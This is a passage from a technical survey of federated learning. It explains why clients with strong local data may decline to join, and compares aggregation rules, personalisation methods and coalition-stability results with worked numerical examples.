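This rule worked as intended on handwritten characters from 350 writers. Setting *q* to 10 raised average accuracy from 75.3% to 76.6%, and accuracy for the worst-served tenth of writers from 35.7% to 42.1%. But it also raised the number of writers who would have done better alone from 16 to 39. Another fair rule, which weights high losses exponentially, raised that number to 56. All of these writers had accurate local models.

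This is because these rules compare clients with one another and ignore what each could achieve alone. Suppose one client gets 60% accuracy from the shared model and 40% from its own, while another gets 95% and 94%. A fair rule would try to help the first client because its shared-model accuracy is lower, even though it already gains 20 points by taking part. If the rule raises that client to 65% and lowers the other to 93%, the accuracies are more equal, but the second client leaves because it now does better alone.

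On Reddit, the fair rule made almost no difference. Of about 18,500 users, 53 did better with their own local model than with the shared one under plain averaging, and 50 did under the mildest fair setting. Stronger settings lowered accuracy too much to be useful. Using distillation during training as well as afterwards cut the number who did better alone to 27. Iacob and colleagues' local models averaged only 4.5% accuracy, against 18.6% for the shared model, so very few users could have done better alone under any rule. Their counts are not comparable with the 9% that Yu and colleagues found.

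### Aggregation that counts satisfied clients

The alternative is to design the aggregation rule around each client's option to use its own local model instead. In *To Federate or Not To Federate*, Cho, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues (2022) proposed a rule that tries to maximise the number of clients for which the shared model beats the local one. They first called it IncFL and later MaxFL.

A direct count of such clients is no use for training, because it stays flat until a client crosses its threshold and then jumps. Cho and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve and minimise

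(1/M) Σₖ σ(Fₖ(w) − ρₖ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here *M* is the number of clients and ρₖ is the loss of client *k*'s local model. The gradient of this sum weights each client by σ(1 − σ), computed at the gap between that client's two losses. The weight is 0.25 if the two models are equally good, but only about 0.045 if the gap is 3 in either direction. The rule therefore gives little weight to clients that are much better off in the federation or much better off alone. A client whose local model is far ahead has little influence because changing the shared model enough to attract it might drive several others away.

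Cho and colleagues analyze a case with two clients, each estimating the average of its own data. Plain averaging gives both clients the midpoint between their estimates. If half the distance between the true averages is five times the typical error of a local estimate, the midpoint beats the local estimate for under 2% of clients on average. The new rule also picks the midpoint when the two averages are close. When they are far apart, it picks a point near one of them, which fits the other client poorly.

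In the experiments, every client had to take part for ten rounds and could then leave or return depending on whether the shared model beat its own. On clothing images divided among 100 clients, the shared model built by plain averaging ended up appealing to 4% of clients, with an average accuracy of 43.7%, compared with 37% and 70.9% under the new rule. The share was 5% with FedProx and zero with SCAFFOLD and q-FFL. On handwritten characters with 500 clients, the new rule raised the share from 2% to 25%. When clients left, the shared model got worse, which led more clients to leave.

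These are large improvements for the server, but clients may have gained very little. Cho and colleagues also tested the finished models on new clients that had not helped to train them. On clothing images, the share that preferred the shared model to their own rose from 8% to 55%. But the average accuracy clients could get by using the better of the two models rose only from 98.5% to 98.8%. Most of the clients that came to prefer the shared model must have been choosing between two models of nearly the same quality, so even a small drawback to joining could have kept them out.

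Local fine-tuning had much of the same effect as the new rule. When the new clients fine-tuned the plainly averaged model for five steps, the share that preferred it to their own model rose from 8% to 39%. With the new rule, the same fine-tuning raised the share only from 55% to 56%.

### Asking clients what would keep them in

MaxFL works out its weights from the gaps in loss. Yashwanth and colleagues instead let each client tell the server how its benefit depends on its weight. Their method, FedUCA (2026), is meant for small groups of organisations and works as follows:

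1. The server sends each client the shared model θ and the weight αₖ that the client's model had in it.
2. The client subtracts its own part, computing (θ − αₖθₖ)/(1 − αₖ), where θₖ is the model it sent. The result is what the others would have produced without it.
3. It trains locally, blends its new model with that remainder in different proportions *r*, and measures the accuracy of each blend on records it has held back. Accuracy is usually highest somewhere between none of its own model and nothing else.
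4. It fits a curve of the form −ar² + br + c to these measurements and sends the server the three coefficients, along with the lowest accuracy it will accept.
5. The server looks for weights that add up to one and bring every client up to its minimum. If it can't satisfy everyone, it makes the sum of the squared shortfalls as small as possible.

To leave a safety margin, the server also draws up five sets of weights, requires a client's average accuracy across them to reach the minimum, and then uses the average of the weights. Because the curve bends downwards, accuracy at the average weight is at least as high as the average accuracy (Jensen's inequality). On CIFAR-10 with ten clients, participation was 29% with one set of weights and 53% with five.

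In that test, plain averaging kept only 11% of clients, and Cho and colleagues' rule kept 10%. The shared model's accuracy was 66.9% with FedUCA, 32.4% with Cho and colleagues' rule and 16.6% with plain averaging. Plain averaging did badly in large part because the first shared model, an average of very different models, was poor. Most clients rejected it, so the server never received enough updates to improve it. When Yashwanth and colleagues made every client take part for the first five rounds, accuracy with plain averaging reached 47.7%.

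FedUCA's lead also depends on how clients decide whether to take part. The fitted curve is slightly optimistic because it predicts how good a model would be before the server has built it. When clients judged the actual shared model instead, FedUCA's participation fell to 40% and its accuracy to 58%. In another test, all methods used the same threshold, a mixture of local and shared accuracy. FedUCA then kept 44% of clients, and plain averaging with the five compulsory rounds kept 43%. With a different split of the data, FedUCA kept 33% and plain averaging kept 5%.

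A client can also lie about its minimum. Exaggeration backfires with MaxFL, which gives less weight to a client that reports a very large gap because the shared model seems unlikely to meet its minimum. When a tenth of the clients inflated their losses and sent noisy updates, accuracy on the clothing images fell by only about 1.5 points. FedUCA assumes that clients are honest. When all of them raised their stated minimum by 5%, participation fell from 53% to 40%. When they raised it by 10%, participation fell to 1.3% and the shared model was hardly better than guessing.

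Yashwanth and colleagues argue that if one client finds it profitable to exaggerate, all of them will, and then everyone loses. They did not test what happens when only one client exaggerates. A client with strong local data can make the most credible threat to leave. The weights must add up to one, so any extra weight it bargains for comes from the other clients.

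## Personalised variants: giving each client its own model

MaxFL and FedUCA are both designed to produce one model that as many clients as possible will accept. Personalised federated learning instead gives each client a different model. Yu and colleagues did this by fine-tuning the finished model locally for each Reddit user. Other methods build the personal models during training, and they differ in how much a client takes from the others and what it sends them.

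### Mixing a local and a global model

The simplest form is a weighted mixture. Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi (2020), in *Adaptive Personalized Federated Learning*, define client *k*'s personalised model as

αₖ × (local model) + (1 − αₖ) × (global model)

where αₖ lies between zero and one. Their method, APFL, trains the global model in the usual way, so a client still sends updates to it. The client also trains a local part, which it keeps. If the model is a single number, with a local value of 2, a global value of 3 and an α of 0.9, the mixture is 2.1.

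Deng and colleagues choose α to minimise an upper bound on the mixture's error. The bound has the form 2(1 − α)²A + 2α²B, which is smallest when α = A/(A + B). The term A grows as the client's data differ more from the average client's, and B shrinks as the client collects more data. A client with plentiful or unusual data should therefore rely mainly on its local part. They also write that the "key incentive to participate" is a lower error on the client's own data. By their formula, a client with a small B has little error left to remove.

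Li, Hu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Ditto* that, without some further constraint, training can cancel the global part of a mixed model. In the example, the local part can move from 2 to about 1.89. The mixture is then 0.9 × 1.89 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.0, which is what the client would have had without joining.

### A personal model pulled towards the shared one

Ditto avoids this by penalising distance from the global model. If *w* is the global model and Fₖ is the client's average loss on its own records, the personalised model *v* minimises

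Fₖ(v) + (λ/2) ‖v − w‖²

FedProx uses the same penalty, but only to train a better shared model. Ditto uses it to train a separate model that the client keeps. When λ is zero, *v* is the local model, and as λ grows, *v* approaches the global one.

With one number, a local optimum of 2 and a global model at 3, the client minimises

½(v − 2)² + (λ/2)(v − 3)²

The slope of this expression is (v − 2) + λ(v − 3), and it is zero at

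v = (2 + 3λ)/(1 + λ)

A λ of 1 puts the personal model halfway, at 2.5. A λ of 1/9 puts it at 2.1.

Li and colleagues work out the best λ for a simple case in which each client estimates a number from *n* noisy records. Let σ² be the variance of the noise in one record and τ² the variance of the true values across clients. If nobody sabotages the training, the best choice is

λ = σ²/(nτ²)

Suppose σ² is 1,000 times τ². A client with 1,000 records should use a λ of 1, and a client with 9,000 should use 1/9. The derivation assumes every client has the same *n*, but in a large federation the formula holds for each client separately. The more data a client has, or the less alike the clients are, the less it should rely on the shared model.

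A round of Ditto is a FedAvg round with one extra step. Each client trains a copy of *w* and sends back the change as usual, but it also separately trains its personal model, with the penalty for moving away from *w*, and keeps the result.

The personal model has no effect on what the client sends, so λ controls only how strongly the shared model influences the personal one. Suppose the client with the optimum at 2 has a fifth of the weight in the average, and the other clients' models average 3.25. The shared model is then 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 3.25 = 3.0, so the client moves it by 0.25, whatever its λ. With a λ of 1/9, the shared model moves the client's personal model by only 0.1.

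Dinh, Tran and Nguyen (2020), in *Personalized Federated Learning with Moreau Envelopes*, use the same penalty in a different way. In their method, pFedMe, the global model itself minimises the average of the clients' penalised losses:

(1/K) Σₖ min over θ of [Fₖ(θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − w‖²]

The client starts from a copy of *w*, finds the personal model θ that is best for that copy, and moves the copy a little towards θ. After repeating this several times, it sends the copy to the server, which averages the copies it receives. The size of each move is proportional to λ(w − θ), so here λ also affects what the client contributes to the shared model. When *w* is 3, the client's gradient for the shared model would be 1 in ordinary training. In pFedMe it is 0.5 if λ is 1, and 0.1 if λ is 1/9.

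Dinh and colleagues remark that a small λ suits clients with enough useful data and a large λ suits clients with unreliable data, but they used the same λ for every client in their experiments. If clients could choose their own λ, a strong client would choose a small one, and its personal model would draw little from the shared model. In pFedMe the client would then also contribute little to the shared model, while in Ditto it would contribute as much as before.

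Ditto's advantage over the global model depends on the data. On handwritten characters from many writers, local models averaged 62.8% accuracy, the global model 80.4%, plain fine-tuning 81.5% and Ditto 83.6%. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the global model, fine-tuning and Ditto all scored between 91.1% and 91.4%, while local models scored 69.2%.

Ditto can also make joining less risky. In one test on clothing images, half the clients were malicious and scaled up their harmful updates. The global model's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 27.5%, but honest clients using Ditto got 87.3%, about the same as the 87.6% they would have got by training alone. Li and colleagues assumed, however, that clients could tell the attack was strong and choose a smaller λ.

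To test pFedMe, Dinh and colleagues gave each of 20 clients images of two digits from MNIST. A small neural network reached 99.5% accuracy with pFedMe and 98.8% with FedAvg. Telling two digits apart is easy, so a local model might have done just as well, but the experiment did not include one.

### A shared body with private output layers

A neural network for images can be divided into a body, whose layers turn the image into a list of useful features, and a head, which turns those features into an answer. Arivazhagan, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Learning with Personalization Layers*, have clients share the body but keep their own heads. Their method, FedPer, minimises the average over clients of

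loss of headₖ(body(x))

In each round, a client trains both parts on its own data and sends only the body to the server, which averages the bodies as in FedAvg. No other client receives the head. Ten drug companies wanted the same feature when they built a federation called MELLODDY.

A private head lets clients give different answers to the same input. Arivazhagan and colleagues tested this with 30 people's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how attractive they found photographs from Flickr. Plain averaging did about as well as random guessing, while FedPer learned individual tastes. On CIFAR-10 with ten clients, FedPer's lead over plain averaging was large when each client had only four of the ten categories, and it shrank as the clients' data became more alike. FedPer's accuracy also varied less from client to client.

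Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning*, change the order of training. In their method, FedRep, the client first trains its head for many steps while the body stays fixed. It then trains the body with the head fixed, and sends the body. The aim is to find

the body that minimises (1/K) Σₖ [lowest loss client *k* can reach with any head]

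so it makes sense to get each head close to its best before changing the body. Pillutla, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning with Partial Model Personalization*, analyse both schedules. The private part doesn't have to be the output layer, either. Pillutla and colleagues also consider adapters, which are small extra modules inside a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

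Collins and colleagues prove how much sharing can reduce the number of records each client needs in a simple linear model. Each record has *d* measurements, but only *k* combinations of them matter, and these are the same for every client. A client training alone needs a number of records proportional to *d*. In a federation of *n* clients, each needs a number proportional to d/n + log(n). With 1,000 measurements and 100 clients, and ignoring the constants, that is about 15 records instead of 1,000.

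Collins and colleagues conclude that federation helps each client. But their calculation assumes that clients have equal amounts of data, and it concerns how many records they need to learn the shared features. A client with far more than *d* records can learn these features by itself. Reducing the number of records needed helps clients that have fewer, and only if the same features matter to everyone.

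### A starting point that adapts quickly

Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Personalized Federated Learning*, judge a shared model by how well it works after each client has taken a training step from it. Their method, Per-FedAvg, minimises

(1/K) Σₖ Fₖ(w − α∇Fₖ(w))

where α is now the size of that step. This can lead to a very different shared model. Suppose two clients have equal weight and losses of ½(w − 2)² and (9/2)(w − 3)². The ordinary average loss is lowest at 2.9, close to the client for which errors cost more. But with an α of 0.1, one step takes that client nine-tenths of the way to its optimum, while the other covers only a tenth of its distance. The best starting point turns out to be 2.1. One step from there brings the two clients to 2.09 and 2.91, whereas from 2.9 they would reach 2.81 and 2.99. Per-FedAvg thus favours clients that adapt slowly.

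To train such a starting point, a client takes a trial step on one batch of its data and computes the gradient at the new position on another batch. It uses that gradient to adjust the starting point, correcting for how the trial step depends on *w*. After several adjustments, it sends the new starting point to the server, which averages as usual. The exact correction takes a lot of computation, so Fallah and colleagues tested two approximations.

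One experiment divided CIFAR-10 among 50 clients. Half the clients had images from five categories each, and the rest had images mostly from one. After one local step, the FedAvg model reached 40.5% accuracy, Per-FedAvg without the correction 47.0%, and Per-FedAvg with an approximate correction 50.4%. With fewer local steps in training and a larger α, Per-FedAvg without the correction reached only 25.3%, compared with 36.0% for FedAvg and 46.3% for the corrected version.

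However, one step of fine-tuning is a severe limit, and a hospital could continue for as long as it liked. *Improving Federated Learning Personalization via Model Agnostic Meta Learning* (2019) argues that FedAvg, with its many local steps, already trains a model that adapts well. When Collins and colleagues fine-tuned FedAvg's model for ten passes, it beat Per-FedAvg on all seven of their tests.

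### Grouping similar clients

The remaining approach trains one model for each group of similar clients. Ghosh, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning*, assume that there are a fixed number of groups and that nobody knows in advance who belongs to which. For each group, their method, IFCA, tries to find the model with the lowest expected loss on that group's data:

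1. The server sends every client all the group models.
2. Each client measures their losses on its own data and picks the model with the lowest.
3. It trains that model and sends back the update, along with the number of the group it chose.
4. The server averages the updates within each group.

Clients download several models in each round but upload only one. The server also learns which clients resemble each other.

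Ghosh and colleagues created four clear groups by rotating MNIST digits by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. With 50 images per client, IFCA reached 94.2% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for one global model and 63.3% for local models. With 200 images per client, the figures were 95.3%, 89.7% and 80.1%. Quadrupling each client's data cut the gain from joining rather than training alone from 31 percentage points to 15.

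Real clients may not form such tidy groups. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that other methods did better than a similar clustering method on handwriting from many writers, and suggest that those data may have no clear groups. IFCA also requires the number of groups as an input. *Your Data, My Model* (2024) set this number to two on artificial data with five groups, and IFCA's errors were much larger than those of a method that doesn't require it.

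Other versions use different information to form the groups. Firdaus and Rhee (2024), in *Personalized Federated Learning for Statistical Heterogeneity*, describe one that groups clients whose updates point in similar directions. In the method from *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* (2026), the server forms the first groups from a table of similarities between clients. *An Improved Algorithm for Clustered Federated Learning* (2022) describes "soft" versions, in which one client's records can belong to different groups. This might suit a general hospital that treats both children and adults. A hospital unlike any other may still end up alone in its group, so its group model is the same as its local model.

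### Tests against fine-tuning and local training

Collins and colleagues compared most of these methods with fine-tuning and purely local models. For fine-tuning, they retrained only the head of the FedAvg model for ten passes over each client's data. The table gives average accuracy across clients, in percent.

| Data | Records per client | Local | Fine-tuned FedAvg | APFL | Per-FedAvg | Ditto | FedPer | FedRep |
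|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 categories each | 500 | 89.8 | 87.7 | 83.8 | 82.3 | 85.4 | 87.1 | 87.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 categories each | 50 | 78.3 | 82.0 | 82.4 | 67.4 | 80.4 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 categories each | 500 | 70.7 | 73.7 | 72.3 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 73.8 | 75.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 5 categories each | 500 | 75.3 | 79.3 | 78.2 | 72.1 | 78.9 | 76.0 | 79.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 categories each | 500 | 41.3 | 55.4 | 55.4 | 52.5 | 56.3 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
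| Tweets, positive or negative | 72 on average | 69.9 | 71.9 | 69.9 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 72.1 | 72.4 |
| Handwritten letters | 148 on average | 60.9 | 72.4 | 70.7 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 76.9 | 78.6 |

The top two rows are the most informative about clients with strong data. In both, each client had to recognise only two categories, and the total number of photographs was the same, but the number each client held differed. Clients with 500 photographs each did better training alone than with any of the federated methods. When clients had 50 each, FedRep beat local training by five points.

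The amount of data a client needs to do well alone also depends on the task. With 500 photographs from five categories instead of two, local accuracy fell from 90% to 71%, and FedRep was five points more accurate. A company with a narrow task may therefore do well alone with a modest number of records, while a company with a broader task and just as many records could need the federation.

The more elaborate methods gained little over fine-tuning. FedRep led fine-tuning by six points on handwriting and by two or less in the other rows, except one where fine-tuning was slightly ahead. Fine-tuning beat Ditto in six of the seven rows, although Ditto had beaten fine-tuning in Li and colleagues' handwriting test. Each method did best in tests run by its own inventors, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

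More recent work also favours fine-tuning, provided that the shared model is good. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) trained a global model with a new method, FedDr+, and then fine-tuned it for each client. In every setting tested, this did better than methods that create personal models in a single stage. The method's inventors again made the comparison themselves, but the two-stage approach is a simple one.

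The main danger of fine-tuning is fitting the model too closely to a client's few examples. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) proposes training only the last layer at first, then the whole network. It measures both average accuracy and how much accuracy varies between clients. The table above gives only averages, so it can't show whether the clients with the best data gained or lost.

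### A gain for everyone, but not an equal one

Firdaus and Rhee present personalisation as a response to clients who are reluctant to take part because the global model works badly for them. It addresses that complaint, and a client can still use its local model wherever that works better. In simple estimation models with ideal weights for each client, no group would do better by breaking away.

But the gains can be very unequal. In Li and colleagues' estimation problem, suppose the federation is so large that the shared model sits at the true average of the clients' values. The expected squared error of the best personalised model is then

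(error of the local model)/(1 + λ)

Joining halves the error of the client with 1,000 records and a λ of 1. It reduces the error of the client with 9,000 records and a λ of 1/9 by only a tenth, and that error was already one-ninth as large. If the small client's local error is 1, joining reduces it by 0.5 and reduces the large client's error by about 0.011, so the small client gains 45 times as much. The large client would stay out if the drawbacks of joining outweighed a gain of 0.011, even with the best possible personalised model.

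Volume weighting gives a large client with distinctive data an incentive to contribute all of it, and personalisation may also weaken that incentive. In the Ditto example, if the client with the optimum at 2 sent nothing, the shared model would move from 3.0 to 3.25. If the client had to use the shared model, it would be affected by the full 0.25 change. With a λ of 1/9, its personal model moves only from 2.1 to 2.125. The client therefore loses very little by holding back its data if it can still get the shared model.

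A strong contributor's rivals could lose much more than it would, because they may depend more on the shared model. Private heads keep some of a client's knowledge from its rivals, but its data still improve the body of the model, which everyone receives. Grouping clients limits who benefits, but it puts each client with those whose data are most like its own. For a bank, these could well be the banks competing for the same customers.

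The shared part can help newcomers too. Collins and colleagues show that in their linear model, a client that joins after training has only a head left to learn, so it needs a number of records proportional only to *k*, the number of features that matter. They count this as an advantage of FedRep, and it would benefit a new hospital. But it gives a company whose large archive keeps competitors out of its market a reason not to help train the body, unless the federation also controls who can use the body afterwards.

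## A three-client estimation game: when a coalition holds together

In a group of three or four hospitals, each member changes the shared model much more than a single client would in a federation of thousands, and each can choose its partners. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020) worked out in *Model-sharing Games* which groups such clients would form if each cared only about the expected error of its own model.

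### The error alone and in a group

Each client in their model wants to estimate a single number, its own true mean. A client could be a town that wants to know its true rate of coronavirus infection, with daily case counts as its records. The counts vary from day to day even when the true rate doesn't, and the true rates differ between towns. Let μₑ be the average variance of one record around its client's true mean, and let σ² be the variance of the true means across clients. (In Li and colleagues' formula for Ditto, σ² stood for the noise instead.)

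A client that works alone averages its nⱼ records. The errors in the records partly cancel, so its expected squared error is

μₑ/nⱼ

In a group, the server averages the clients' estimates in proportion to their records, as federated averaging does. If the group has *N* records in total, the noise in this average is μₑ/N, which is smaller than before. But the average now also includes other clients' true means. Client *j*'s own mean differs from the population average by some amount, and the group model misses a share (N − nⱼ)/N of that difference, because that is the weight the other clients have. Each other client *i* adds its own difference with weight nᵢ/N. These differences are independent, so their expected squares add up, and the total error is

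μₑ/N + σ² [Σ_{i≠j} nᵢ² + (N − nⱼ)²]/N²

Statisticians call the first term variance and the second bias. A client that works alone has zero bias. Each new partner lowers its variance, but joining a group can add bias, so whether to join depends on whether the drop in variance is larger than the added bias.

Donahue and Kleinberg prove that the same formulas hold for linear regression when each client has many more records than the model has coefficients. Their proof does not cover neural networks.

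### Three clients

In the main examples μₑ is 10 and σ² is 1. The table gives the expected errors of clients A, B and C.

| Records held by A, B, C | Everyone alone | A and B together, C alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 |
| 5, 5, 25 | 2, 2, 0.40 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.40 | 1.55, 1.55, 0.41 |
| 25, 25, 25 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.40 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 |

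With five records each, all three clients do best in the grand coalition, where they all train together. Joining cuts each client's noise from 2 to 0.67, which outweighs the 0.67 of bias it adds. With 25 records each, they all do best alone, because their noise is only 0.40 and even removing all of it would not offset the 0.67 of bias.

For *M* clients with *n* records each, the formula simplifies to

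σ² + (μₑ/n − σ²)/M

As the group grows, the error approaches σ², because the shared model approaches the average of everyone's true means. A client gains from that only if the error of its own model, μₑ/n, is above σ². The threshold is therefore n = μₑ/σ², or ten records here, and every extra partner lowers the error for clients with fewer records and raises it for clients with more.

The middle row is closest to the case of a strong contributor. When C joins, its noise falls from 0.40 to 0.29, but it gains a bias of 0.12 and ends up slightly worse off. A and B are better off in the grand coalition than alone, but they do better still as a pair without C. C would supply 25 of the 35 records, so the shared estimate would be close to C's true mean, not theirs.

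A single small partner would lower C's error to 0.389, so a client above the threshold can still benefit from a group if the group is small. But B would do better with A, because its error would be 1.5 with A and 1.72 with C.

### How two clients divide a gain

The formula also shows how much each side gains. Suppose a client with *n* records pairs with one that has *m*. Subtracting each client's error in the pair from its error alone gives

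- a reduction of m²K for the client with *n* records
- a reduction of n²K for the client with *m* records

where K = μₑ/(nm(n + m)) − 2σ²/(n + m)² is the same for both.

Both reductions have the same sign, so the two clients always agree on whether to pair up. *Fairness in model-sharing games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2021) gives an example in which a client with six records has an error of 1.67 alone. With a partner that has 20 records, its error falls to 1.57 and the partner's falls from 0.50 to 0.49. If the partner has 30 records, neither error changes, and if it has 40, both rise.

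Pairing lowers both clients' errors, but the client with less data gains far more. When C, with 25 records, pairs with a client that has five, C's error falls by 0.011 and its partner's by 0.278, 25 times as much. A client with ten times its partner's data lowers the partner's error by a hundred times as much as its own.

*Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2021) proves a related result for larger groups. A client working alone gains by joining a group exactly when this lowers the total error, with each client's error weighted by its number of records. By the same algebra, the newcomer's error and the existing members' weighted average error rise or fall together. So in this model, a strong client that stays out purely because joining would make it less accurate does the group no harm on average. It does harm the group if joining would have made it slightly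 more accurate but it stays out for another reason, such as cost.

If a client would rather work alone than join a given group, so would any client with more records, and if a member wants to leave, so does every larger member. One can therefore find the arrangement with the lowest total error by adding clients to a single group, from smallest to largest, and stopping at the first one that would do better alone.

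### What makes a group stable

Whether clients would actually settle into an arrangement depends on which moves they can make. Donahue and Kleinberg use two standard tests from game theory:

- An arrangement has individual stability if no client can gain by moving on its own, either to work alone or to join another group whose members would be no worse off for admitting it. The members it leaves behind have no say.
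- An arrangement has core stability if no set of clients could form a new group in which every one of them does better.

*Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (Hasan, 2026) also uses Nash stability, under which a group cannot turn anyone away. If A joined B and C, who were already training together, A's error would fall from 2 to 1.55 and B's from 1.72 to 1.55, but C's would rise from 0.39 to 0.41. C can therefore refuse A under individual stability, but not under Nash stability.

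When A, B and C hold 5, 5 and 25 records, the only arrangement that passes either of Donahue and Kleinberg's tests is the one where A and B form a coalition and C stays alone. The grand coalition of all three fails because C would leave. A coalition of B and C fails because B would leave to join A.

A stable arrangement may not have the lowest total error. Suppose three clients have 1, 8 and 15 records. The total is lowest when the two smaller clients train together. But the client with one record can cut its error from 2.69 to 2.38 by moving to the largest client, which accepts because its own error falls from 0.667 to 0.633. This leaves the client with eight records alone, and its error rises from 1.14 to 1.25. It stays alone because joining the other two would give it an error of 1.253. The move raises the total error by less than half a percent. Donahue and Kleinberg also prove that the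 total error of an individually stable arrangement is never more than nine times the lowest possible.

Under plain averaging, stability depends on how the clients' sizes compare with the threshold μₑ/σ². If every client's size is at or below the threshold, the grand coalition is core-stable, even if their sizes differ. If every client's size is above it, the only core-stable arrangement is for each client to work alone. When small clients of one size are below the threshold and large clients of another size are above it, Donahue and Kleinberg show how to construct an individually stable arrangement.

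That arrangement may still fail the core test. In one counterexample, μₑ is 100, and 70 small clients train with three large ones while at least four other large clients work alone. No single client can gain by moving, but 68 of the small clients could form a new group with four of the lone large ones, and all 72 would do better. Their error would fall only from 1.107 to 1.105 for the small clients and from 0.9434 to 0.9431 for the large ones, which is hardly enough for real organisations to renegotiate a contract.

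### What personal weights change

So far, all clients in a group have used the same model. Donahue and Kleinberg also analyse two forms of personalisation. In the coarse-grained form, each client mixes its local model with the global one, as in APFL. In the fine-grained form, each client chooses a separate weight for every other client's model. For both forms, Donahue and Kleinberg assume that clients use the best possible weights.

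The example has three clients with 30 records each and one with 300. All are above the threshold of ten, so none would join a plain average.

| Arrangement | Error with 30 records | Error with 300 records |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alone | 0.333 | 0.0333 |
| All four, plain average | 1.48 | 0.097 |
| Three small clients together, coarse-grained | 0.278 | 0.0333 |
| All four, coarse-grained | 0.280 | 0.0326 |
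| All four, fine-grained | 0.269 | 0.0326 |

The large client's error is the same in both cases, because its three partners are the same size and it gains nothing from being able to weight them separately. Donahue and Kleinberg's tables show 0.0326 in one case and 0.0325 in the other only because of rounding.

With personal weights, every client does better in the grand coalition than working alone. A client can rely mostly on its own model, but the best mixture always gives some weight to the others. In the coarse-grained form, the grand coalition is therefore individually stable whatever the clients' sizes.

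A coalition of all the clients isn't always core stable. The three small clients have an error of 0.280 with the large client and 0.278 without it, so they would do better to leave together. The large client supplies 300 of the 390 records behind the global model, so a small client that mixes in that model gets mostly the large client's estimate. The strongest contributor wants to join, but the others would rather exclude it. Donahue and Kleinberg show that when clients come in only two sizes, one of two arrangements is always core stable: either everyone trains together, or the small clients form one group and the large clients another.

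Fine-grained weights remove this problem. To find the best ones, first give each client *i* the number

Vᵢ = σ² + μₑ/nᵢ

which measures how far its estimate tends to be from the population average. Whatever weight a client doesn't put on its own model, it divides among the others in proportion to 1/Vᵢ. In the example, a small client puts 81% on its own model, 7.5% on the large client's and 5.8% on each of the other two. The large client has ten times their data but gets only slightly more weight, because by this point most of the error comes from real differences between clients, which more records can't reduce. The large client puts 98% on its own model.

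With these weights, the grand coalition is the best arrangement for every client and the only core-stable one. This is because a client in the grand coalition can do anything it could do in a smaller group, by giving zero weight to the models of clients outside that group.

But the large client's error falls by only about 2%, while the small clients' errors fall by 16% in the coarse-grained form and 19% in the fine-grained one. In absolute terms, a small client's error falls about 85 times as much as the large client's under fine-grained weights. Donahue and Kleinberg's paper on fairness implies that, under ideal fine-grained weights, the smaller of any two clients always gets at least as large a percentage reduction in its error.

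So a proof that the grand coalition is stable can rest on a gain of 0.0008. The result assumes that joining is free.

### Clean and corrupted data

Donahue and Kleinberg's model uses μₑ, an average over all clients, so its clients are known to differ in how much data they have but not in how clean the data are. A University of Padua simulation, reported in *Evaluating Coalition Stability in Federated Learning Under Voluntary Client Participation*, covers clients whose data differ in cleanness. Zal, Marchioro and Badia gave ten clients about 350 training examples each and corrupted the data of some of them.

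Zal and colleagues used two datasets, one of emails to sort into spam and non-spam and one of body-sensor readings from people walking, sitting or climbing stairs. On each they tried logistic regression, a simple classifier whose weights the server averaged, and a set of decision trees, one from each client, which voted on the answer. To corrupt a client's data, they altered 80% of its examples, adding random noise to half of these and blanking out values in the rest. They also gave each label a 20% chance of being changed to a wrong one.

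Each run computed the accuracy of every possible group of two or more clients, 1,013 groups in all. Clients outside the group used their local models. A group counted as stable if every member did better in it than alone and no outsider would gain by joining. This is Nash stability for a single group that cannot refuse newcomers.

When all ten clients had clean data, the grand coalition was stable in 95 to 100 of 100 runs, depending on the dataset and model. It remained stable about 90% of the time as long as more than 40% of clients had clean data. When fewer did, the result varied. For logistic regression on the spam data, smaller groups were stable more often than the grand coalition once many clients had corrupted data. The grand coalition was least likely to be stable when only one client had clean data, and more likely when none did.

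A client with clean data can apparently tolerate quite a few careless partners, but if no other client has clean data, it often does better by itself. The 40% figure depends on these datasets and this amount of corruption, and stronger noise generally made the clean clients less willing to join. Zal and colleagues could not test neural networks because checking every group would have taken too much computation.

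Two features of the simulation also make joining look more attractive than it may be in practice. The simulation did not count the burden of communication, so any improvement in accuracy was enough to keep clients in. Zal and colleagues also measured accuracy on one pooled test set rather than on each client's own cases. A hospital with unusual patients might leave a group that does well on the pooled test. The stability test considered only one client moving at a time, so several clients with clean data might still have gained by leaving together.

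### Unusual clients, costs and rivals

Donahue and Kleinberg assume that a client knows how many records it has but not whether its true mean is far from everyone else's. Their errors are averages over that uncertainty, and the average can hide large differences. Take the three clients with five records each, and suppose one of them has a true mean at distance *d* from the population average. Its expected error in the grand coalition is then

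0.89 + 0.44d²

This error is 0.89 for a perfectly typical client. For a client with *d* above about 1.6, it is more than 2, which is the error the client would have alone. If the true means follow a bell curve, about one client in nine is that unusual. Such a client would join because the group benefits the average client of its size, but it would be worse off.

In practice, a client can find this out by testing the shared model on its own data, as in FedUCA. Many of the Reddit users who did better alone were unusual in this way. The threshold μₑ/σ² concerns only how much data a client has, so it can't identify clients that are strong because their data are unlike everyone else's.

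The model also leaves out the cost of taking part, as Yashwanth and colleagues do. As with the city hospital, a small cost can keep a strong client out even when the group as a whole would gain. If taking part cost C the equivalent of 0.02 in error, that would outweigh the 0.011 it gains from a partner with five records. C would stay out, and the partner would lose its improvement of 0.278.

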